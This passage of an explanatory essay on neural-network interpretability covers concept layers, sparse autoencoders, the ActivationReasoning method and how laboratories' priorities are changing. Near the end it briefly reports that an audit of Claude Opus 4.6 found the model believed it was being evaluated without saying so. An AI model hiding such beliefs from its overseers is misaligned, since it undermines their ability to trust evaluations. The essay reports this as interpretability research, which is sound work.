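Steering clearly affects the text, so the strongest version of the objection is wrong about the finished model. But asking for the concept in the prompt worked about as well overall and produced better writing. The steering results are also weaker evidence about ordinary behaviour than they seem, because the company had trained the model to respond to added concept vectors. A response to such a vector does not establish that the same concept caused a sentence the model wrote without steering.

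For unsteered text, the best evidence that a named concept affects the prediction is the sum at the output layer. Removing only that concept's contribution from the sum changes the word scores by exactly the amount removed, so the concept is a cause at the last step. But most of the model's computation happens earlier, and the sum doesn't show why the concept became active. Even when the contribution is exact, the concept's name may not fully describe what it does. Guide Labs itself gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

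Removing a concept can have side effects too. When the company subtracted the concept for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "publisher" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The unrelated words' vectors pointed away from the concept's vector, so subtracting it raised their scores. The company now subtracts only from words that the concept makes more likely. This stops the side effect without removing its cause, and changing one item in a declarative layer shouldn't require a special rule to protect unrelated items.

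### Rules beside an unexplained path

A list of active concepts also has the binding problem, because it does not record who did what to whom. Rules over concepts allow some composition, for example "if a mole has an irregular border and several colours, it is suspicious". *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) adds a path with concepts and rules to an ordinary vision model, and combines the two by a weighted sum:

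score = w × rules + (1 − w) × vision model

The vision model can make up for missing concepts and bad rules, but people can read only the rule's term. Suppose the rule's weight w is 0.3, a score above 0.5 means "suspicious", and the vision model gives a mole 0.9. The vision model then contributes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the rule gives 1, the total is 0.93. If a doctor then corrects the value for the border and the rule gives 0, the total falls to 0.63, which is still "suspicious", so the rule does not affect this decision even if it is readable and medically sound.

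In this example, correcting the rule could change the verdict only if w were above about 0.44. The same problem arises in CLARION, where a strong enough habit in the network outweighs a rule. Koh and colleagues had excluded such side paths from their definition of a concept bottleneck because they make it impossible to intervene on a concept in isolation.

A designer who needs the extra accuracy can still make the system less misleading by showing both terms and calculating whether the answer would have been the same without the rule. If it would, the rule at most supports the answer, and the system should not present it as the reason for the decision.

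## Sparse autoencoder features used as propositions

Researchers can search a trained language model's activations for concepts it has already learned, without changing its weights. Unlike a concept layer, this approach doesn't require naming the concepts before training. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a few active features out of many. If the features are good enough, a program could treat an active feature as a statement, such as "this text mentions a bridge", and apply rules to it.

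### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

One unit in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of a unit of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as a sum:

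x = Σⱼ aⱼ × fⱼ

Here x is the activation vector, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is the strength of that feature. At any moment, aⱼ is zero for nearly all features.

Suppose three concepts share two units. "Bridge" has the direction (1, 0), "red" has (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" has (−0.5, −0.87). If only "bridge" is active, with a strength of 2, the activation is (2, 0). The dot products of this vector with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative numbers to zero leaves only "bridge", with the correct strength. If "bridge" and "red" are both active with a strength of 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and the same procedure gives each of them 1 instead of 2. If all three concepts are equally active, their vectors sum to zero. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

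A sparse autoencoder tries to find the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns x into a list z, which is often 16 to 64 times as long as x, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W × x + b)

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ × dⱼ + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. W, b, c and the decoder directions dⱼ are numbers that the autoencoder learns by minimising this loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σⱼ zⱼ

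The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest values. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards, usually from the texts that activate each feature most. Early studies of small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, among others.

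### From a feature to a proposition

A feature's activation is an unnamed number, so no logical conclusion can be drawn from it alone. In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) add a name, a threshold and a set of rules. They applied the method to two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using autoencoders that other groups had trained.

Their program keeps a concept dictionary. Each entry consists of a name, a representation built from the autoencoder's features, and a threshold above which the concept counts as active. A person can assign a feature to a concept by hand if its meaning is clear. Usually, though, the program builds the representation from labelled examples, in one of three ways:

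- **Single feature.** The program compares each feature's average activation on tokens labelled "bridge" with its average on other tokens, and picks the feature with the largest difference.
- **Several features.** It picks the features with the largest differences and uses a weighted sum of their activations.
- **Decision tree.** It learns a short series of tests on different features. A tree for "hate" could require features for slurs or demeaning stereotypes, but exclude texts that mention them for educational purposes.

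The program chooses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of "bridge" tokens above the threshold and the share of other tokens below it. Suppose that with a threshold of 1, these shares are 90% and 80%, for an average of 85%. With a threshold of 2, they are 80% and 96%, for an average of 88%, so the program picks 2.

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor guide here, because if only 2% of tokens concerned bridges, a detector that never reported a bridge would be 98% accurate. Balanced accuracy can also mislead when a concept is rare. In 1,000 tokens, a threshold of 2 would find 16 of the 20 "bridge" tokens and wrongly report 39 others, so most of the resulting statements would be false. A rule that requires several concepts at once filters out many of these errors, but a rule with one condition filters out none.

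Helff and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a sentence about a failed selfie on the Golden Gate Bridge in "SF, USA":

1. The autoencoder converts the activation at each token into features.
2. The program calculates a score for every concept at every token and subtracts the threshold. "Bridge" is 0.9 above its threshold at one token, so the program records it as true. It does the same for "San Francisco" and "USA" at their own tokens.
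3. A user has supplied the rule that Bridge, San Francisco and USA together imply Golden Gate Bridge. All three conditions are true, so the program adds "Golden Gate Bridge" to its list, even if no feature stands for it.
4. The program applies any other rules whose conditions are now true, and continues until no rule adds anything new. This is called forward chaining.

For concepts that no single word expresses, the program averages the scores over the whole text. In the same sentence, the average could reveal the sarcasm in the woman's comment, "Well, that went well".

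The program can also steer the model towards a conclusion by changing its activation h:

h′ = h + α × |h| × d

Here d combines the decoder directions of the concept's features and is scaled to a length of about 1. When α is 0.4, the program adds a vector about 40% as long as h.

The Golden Gate rule is easy to read and clearly false. San Francisco has another large bridge, the Bay Bridge, and a text about it would satisfy all three conditions. So would a text about a woman who left San Francisco, USA, to photograph a bridge in Norway, because the rule does not specify where the bridge is. A better rule would fix the first mistake, but the second is an instance of the binding problem, which propositions of this kind have no general way to solve.

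### What the rules added

Helff and colleagues first tested deduction with PrOntoQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories. One puzzle states that Alex is a lempus and asks whether Alex is not fast. The answer is true, which follows from five rules: every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The language models received the rules as text, while ActivationReasoning received them as formulas for a logic solver. Once the solver found the answer, ActivationReasoning steered the model towards "True" or "False" using decoder directions that the researchers picked by hand.

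The researchers also made their own test, Rail2Country, in which the colours of a train's cars match a country's flag. In one version the text names the colours, and in another it uses similes such as "painted like a tomato". A third test, ProverQA, has more natural language and allows the answer "uncertain". These are the percentages of correct answers. In the last column, instruction-tuned versions of the same models wrote out their reasoning several times and took a vote:

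| Task | Model | Direct answer | ActivationReasoning | Written reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, five steps | Llama | 50.3 | 95.3 | 70.5 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | Gemma | 47.9 | 93.5 | 60.4 |
| Trains, named colours | Llama | 41.0 | 74.7 | 91.3 |
| Trains, named colours | Gemma | 35.3 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Trains, similes | Llama | 29.7 | 62.7 | 83.7 |
| Trains, similes | Gemma | 25.7 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
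| ProverQA, hard | Llama | 36.8 | 70.8 | 43.4 |
| ProverQA, hard | Gemma | 25.8 | 69.6 | 49.6 |

On PrOntoQA, Llama with ActivationReasoning did as well at five steps as at one (95.0%). We would expect this, because a solver does not become less reliable as a chain gets longer. The remaining errors presumably come from detecting the concepts or steering the answer. The instruction-tuned Llama scored only 50.6% at five steps with the same structured rules in its prompt, so the gain came from running the rules in a solver rather than from having them available.

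The comparison with direct answers makes the gains look larger than they are. Llama did much better on the trains when it reasoned in writing and voted among its answers than it did with ActivationReasoning, though it used about 11 million tokens instead of about 2,000. The larger models tested, such as GPT-4o, which scored 66.4% on five-step PrOntoQA, are also long out of date. The experiments show that a solver can make a small model much better at deduction, but they provide little evidence about what current models need.

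Translating the text into formulas can also help. In one ProverQA example, the text states that any cat that is a good tracker will help its owner, and that Snuggles is a good tracker. It never states that Snuggles is a cat, so a careful reader could answer "uncertain". The solver's rule applies to any good tracker, so the solver can conclude that Snuggles will help its owner, which the text does not quite support.

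The similes are the best evidence for representing concepts with several features. Plain features detected none of the colours that the text expressed through similes, while ActivationReasoning detected 93% with Llama and 91% with Gemma. However, with Gemma it recognised "like a sunflower" as yellow every time but "like a banana" only 12% of the time.

Results also varied widely between countries. When the text named the colours, Llama alone identified every Spanish and Egyptian train, but with ActivationReasoning it identified only 35% of each and none of the Austrian ones. The printed rules for France and the Netherlands both join blue, white and red with "and", which ignores order, so they cannot distinguish the two countries. Gemma nevertheless identified at least 95% of the trains from each, so the program must have used colour order in some way that the printed rules omit.

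Steering works only within a narrow range of α. On five-step PrOntoQA, Gemma scored 94% with α at 0.4, 75% at 0.3 and 77% at 0.5. At 0.2 and 0.6 it scored about 34%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy also varied with the number of features per concept, from 59% with five features to 94% with seven and 81% with eleven. These results suggest that the system would need tuning for each new task, although Helff and colleagues describe performance as stable across a broad range of settings.

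### Features or ordinary classifiers

The last experiment used BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless exchanges in 14 safety categories, such as terrorism and self-harm. Using the most active feature for each category gave a balanced accuracy of 57.9%. ActivationReasoning reached 73.4% with single features, 79.2% with several features and 83.0% with decision trees. Misinformation was the hardest category. Even decision trees reached only 62.0% on it, compared with 50% for guessing.

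The rules contributed little to this improvement, since they state only that each category is unsafe. Most of it came from using labelled examples to choose features and thresholds. A decision tree over features is a trained classifier, so we need to know whether it beats a classifier that uses the model's activations directly, which the experiment did not include.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn a weight for each number in the activation vector and add up the weighted numbers. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025)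 found that autoencoders at first seemed promising for tasks such as identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods gave similar results.

These findings are a serious problem for ActivationReasoning in its present form, because it needs labelled examples of nearly every concept, and anyone who has them can train a probe instead. The logical part would still work with probes, because the rules work with any method that detects which concepts are active, as Helff and colleagues point out. But probes cannot find concepts that nobody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders may still be worth using for that, and neither negative result rules it out.

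### Split, absorbed and unstable features

The sparsity penalty can also produce features that do not match any ordinary concept. Suppose a text about a greyhound activates two perpendicular directions, "dog" and "greyhound", each with a strength of 1. With two features, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well, with a penalty of only √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours a greyhound feature that includes "dog", and the general "dog" feature becomes inactive on greyhounds. This is called feature absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, such as one for each breed.

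Absorption would be particularly harmful in a system of rules. The rule "if dog, then mammal" would work for most dogs but not for greyhounds, and neither the feature's name nor the texts that activate it most would show why. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points, and learning as matching a person's set to the model's. It distinguishes three kinds of match, from weakest to strongest: detection, separation and approximation. A feature used as the proposition "dog" needs a strong match, because it must be active for nearly all dogs and almost nothing else.

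Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the right features by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four current designs all accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The directions they found were mostly the common ones. In a real model, the features that someone wants a rule about would often be rare.

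The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models but kept parts of each autoencoder random. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders on the usual tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily features could be interpreted, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

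One of the partly random versions still had plenty of room to learn, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to any given feature, but training within this limit could raise that to about 0.6. The results for artificial data don't have this weakness, though real activations may not resemble the artificial data.

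Autoencoders also tend to learn different features when their settings or random starting values change, so a rule written for one autoencoder's features may have no counterpart in another's. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests an explanation. If a concept is a curved surface in activation space, many sets of directions can cover it equally well. Hues, for instance, form a circle, which one autoencoder might divide into red, orange and yellow and another into crimson, amber and lime, without either being wrong. This would also explain why steering with one feature often fails, since a straight push moves the activation off the surface.

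If this is right, the unit of meaning is a group of features, and the group may resemble a domain in a conceptual space. That would support using several features per concept. It would also mean that many of the names people have given to single features are misleading.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a perfect autoencoder might not find everything a model knows. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates the weak claim that networks represent some or many features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way. The essay considers the weak claim well supported. Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both the strong claim and this assumption were true,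 a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

The essay argues that a larger set of features may give less understanding of a network. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions. An autoencoder with capacity for more than six features might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". It would reconstruct the activations well but hide how the network combines colours with shapes. A rule about everything red would then need three conditions instead of one.

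Some features may also make sense only as part of a procedure. A program that repeats a step often uses a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a counter, people probably wouldn't recognise it from a list of texts that activate it.

The most important argument, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, concerns tacit knowledge. A chess player might look up an explicit rule for how knights move, but a collection of habits could produce the same legal moves without representing the rule anywhere. If a network knew how knights move in this second way, a search for a feature that represents the rule would fail. We therefore can't conclude that a network doesn't know a fact just because it has no feature for it.

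The essay gives good reasons to doubt the strong claim but does not show that it is false. ActivationReasoning needs only the weak claim, because its rules use a limited number of concepts and the designers can test whether the program detects them. But the strong claim matters to someone who wants to list all of a model's features and check that each one is safe, because tacit knowledge would not be on the list.

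A feature's meaning may also depend on which other features accompany it. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives the example that "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" but anxiety next to "diagnosis". Claflin trained an autoencoder on one layer of a model with 3 billion parameters, then trained a second network to predict the autoencoder's errors from its features. This reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction was linear, meaning that each feature contributed separately. Most of the missing information was therefore not about interactions, and a larger autoencoder might have captured it. Claflin also found that changing one of his "integration features" affected formal and emotional words in a way that depended on both qualities, but he had selected this feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to them. Interactions are plausible, but this is weak evidence that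 they are a major obstacle. Rules can also express them, for example as "if surprise and diagnosis, then anxiety".

### Giving the features names in advance

Researchers can train the autoencoder to reserve a feature for a concept instead of searching for one that matches it. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They trained GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people, then froze it and attached an autoencoder with 100,000 free features and six reserved for birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city.

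The researchers first trained the autoencoder to reconstruct activations in the usual way, then added three terms to the loss. The first encourages the reserved feature for a question's relation to be the most active. The second penalises correlation between reserved and free features, to reduce leakage. The third trains a small extra network to predict the answer from the reserved features alone.

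At the sixth layer, each relation had its own feature, and the right one was the most active for 91% of questions worded in ways the autoencoder had not seen. An ordinary autoencoder spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features. The reserved features also affected the model's answers. When the researchers asked where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college and amplified the feature for "major", GPT-2 answered "Dance", his major. Such swaps succeeded 85% of the time at a strength of 2, but 54% at 1 and 23% at 10.

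This largely solves the problem of finding a concept's feature, at least for six relations in a small model. But the features represent relations rather than facts. An active "university" feature shows that the question is about someone's university, but not which person or which university. Those details remain in GPT-2's activations and weights, so a program could not use the six features to work out who studied where. Yang and colleagues tested only questions that need a single fact and left chains of several facts to future work.

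Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, ask how far discovered features agree with concepts that people have labelled. They point out that sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks both learn a set of directions and combine them with non-negative weights, so the points each method can reach form a cone. Sparse autoencoders choose directions that give accurate reconstruction, while concept bottlenecks choose directions that agree with labels. Because the two methods share this geometry, the researchers can test whether a few discovered directions combine to give each labelled one.

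They compared autoencoders with concept bottlenecks in three vision models. For ResNet-50, the results were:

| Measure | Birds, trained | Birds, random | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of labelled directions | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Labelled concepts predictable from features (R²) | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Similarity of individual features to labelled concepts | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

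The random autoencoder had better coverage because randomly scattered directions span a wide cone, so coverage alone is a misleading measure. The trained autoencoder did better on the other two measures, which is evidence that it had learned something about the labelled concepts. Its advantage was small for birds because even random features predicted most of the variation in the labelled concepts.

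The last row matters most for propositions because few individual features closely match a labelled concept, although the discovered features jointly contain much of the information in those concepts. This supports representing a concept with several features, as ActivationReasoning does, and suggests that choosing them will usually require labels. Rocchi and colleagues caution that labelled concepts reflect human choices and biases, so agreement with them does not prove that a feature is correct.

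### What the laboratories do now

The leading laboratories still use sparse autoencoders, but at least two no longer treat a complete catalogue of features as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into interpretable components and explaining how these produce behaviour. It now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

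Anthropic still considers reading activations important. Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The company's researchers also continue to work on features. A post in the June issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool, and one in the May issue reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature can steer behaviour.

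They are also developing alternatives. The October issue describes an improved "Jacobian lens", which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents while it works towards an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

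Sentences have a clear advantage over features for a declarative layer because they can record an attitude, as Chalmers's thought logging requires. An example is "The model believes that this is a test." But the training rewards any description that lets the second copy rebuild the activation, even if the description is false. Anthropic's researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, and a program that reasoned from such sentences would need a similar check.

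In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. He attributes the confusing units in an early vision model mostly to flaws in its architecture and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, he finds 99–100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret. He presents his account as a working hypothesis and believes it also holds for language models. If it does, designers could attach names and thresholds to the units themselves, without an autoencoder.

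### Rules, features and the five requirements

The two parts of ActivationReasoning, its rules and its features, meet the requirements to different degrees. The rules are ordinary logic, with its usual strengths and the usual drawback that people have to supply them. Most of the uncertainty is about the features, which connect the rules to the model.

The dictionary's entries are *separable* because a designer can add or remove a concept without changing the others. The underlying features are less separable, because absorption lets one feature take over part of another's meaning, and a newly trained autoencoder may divide up the concepts differently. The entries are *readable* to the extent that their names have passed a test on new examples. A score of 62% for misinformation is too low to trust the name. A name also indicates only that a concept is present, so "There is no bridge in San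 Francisco" would probably activate "Bridge" as well.

Steering makes the conclusions *causally used*, since changing the activation changes the answer. However, the model would not have followed the rules without steering, and the effect depends on finding the right steering strength. The propositions are *composable* through "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the solver can chain them without losing accuracy. But they express much less than structured vectors or ordinary sentences because of the binding problem.

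*Editing* a rule is easy, and the solver uses the new version immediately, without retraining. But the steering still has to overcome the old fact in the model's weights. The experiments don't test this, because the model has no old facts about PrOntoQA's made-up categories, and the train puzzles use real flags. A better test would change the rule for France to green, white and red and check whether the model still answers "Italy" for a train in those colours.
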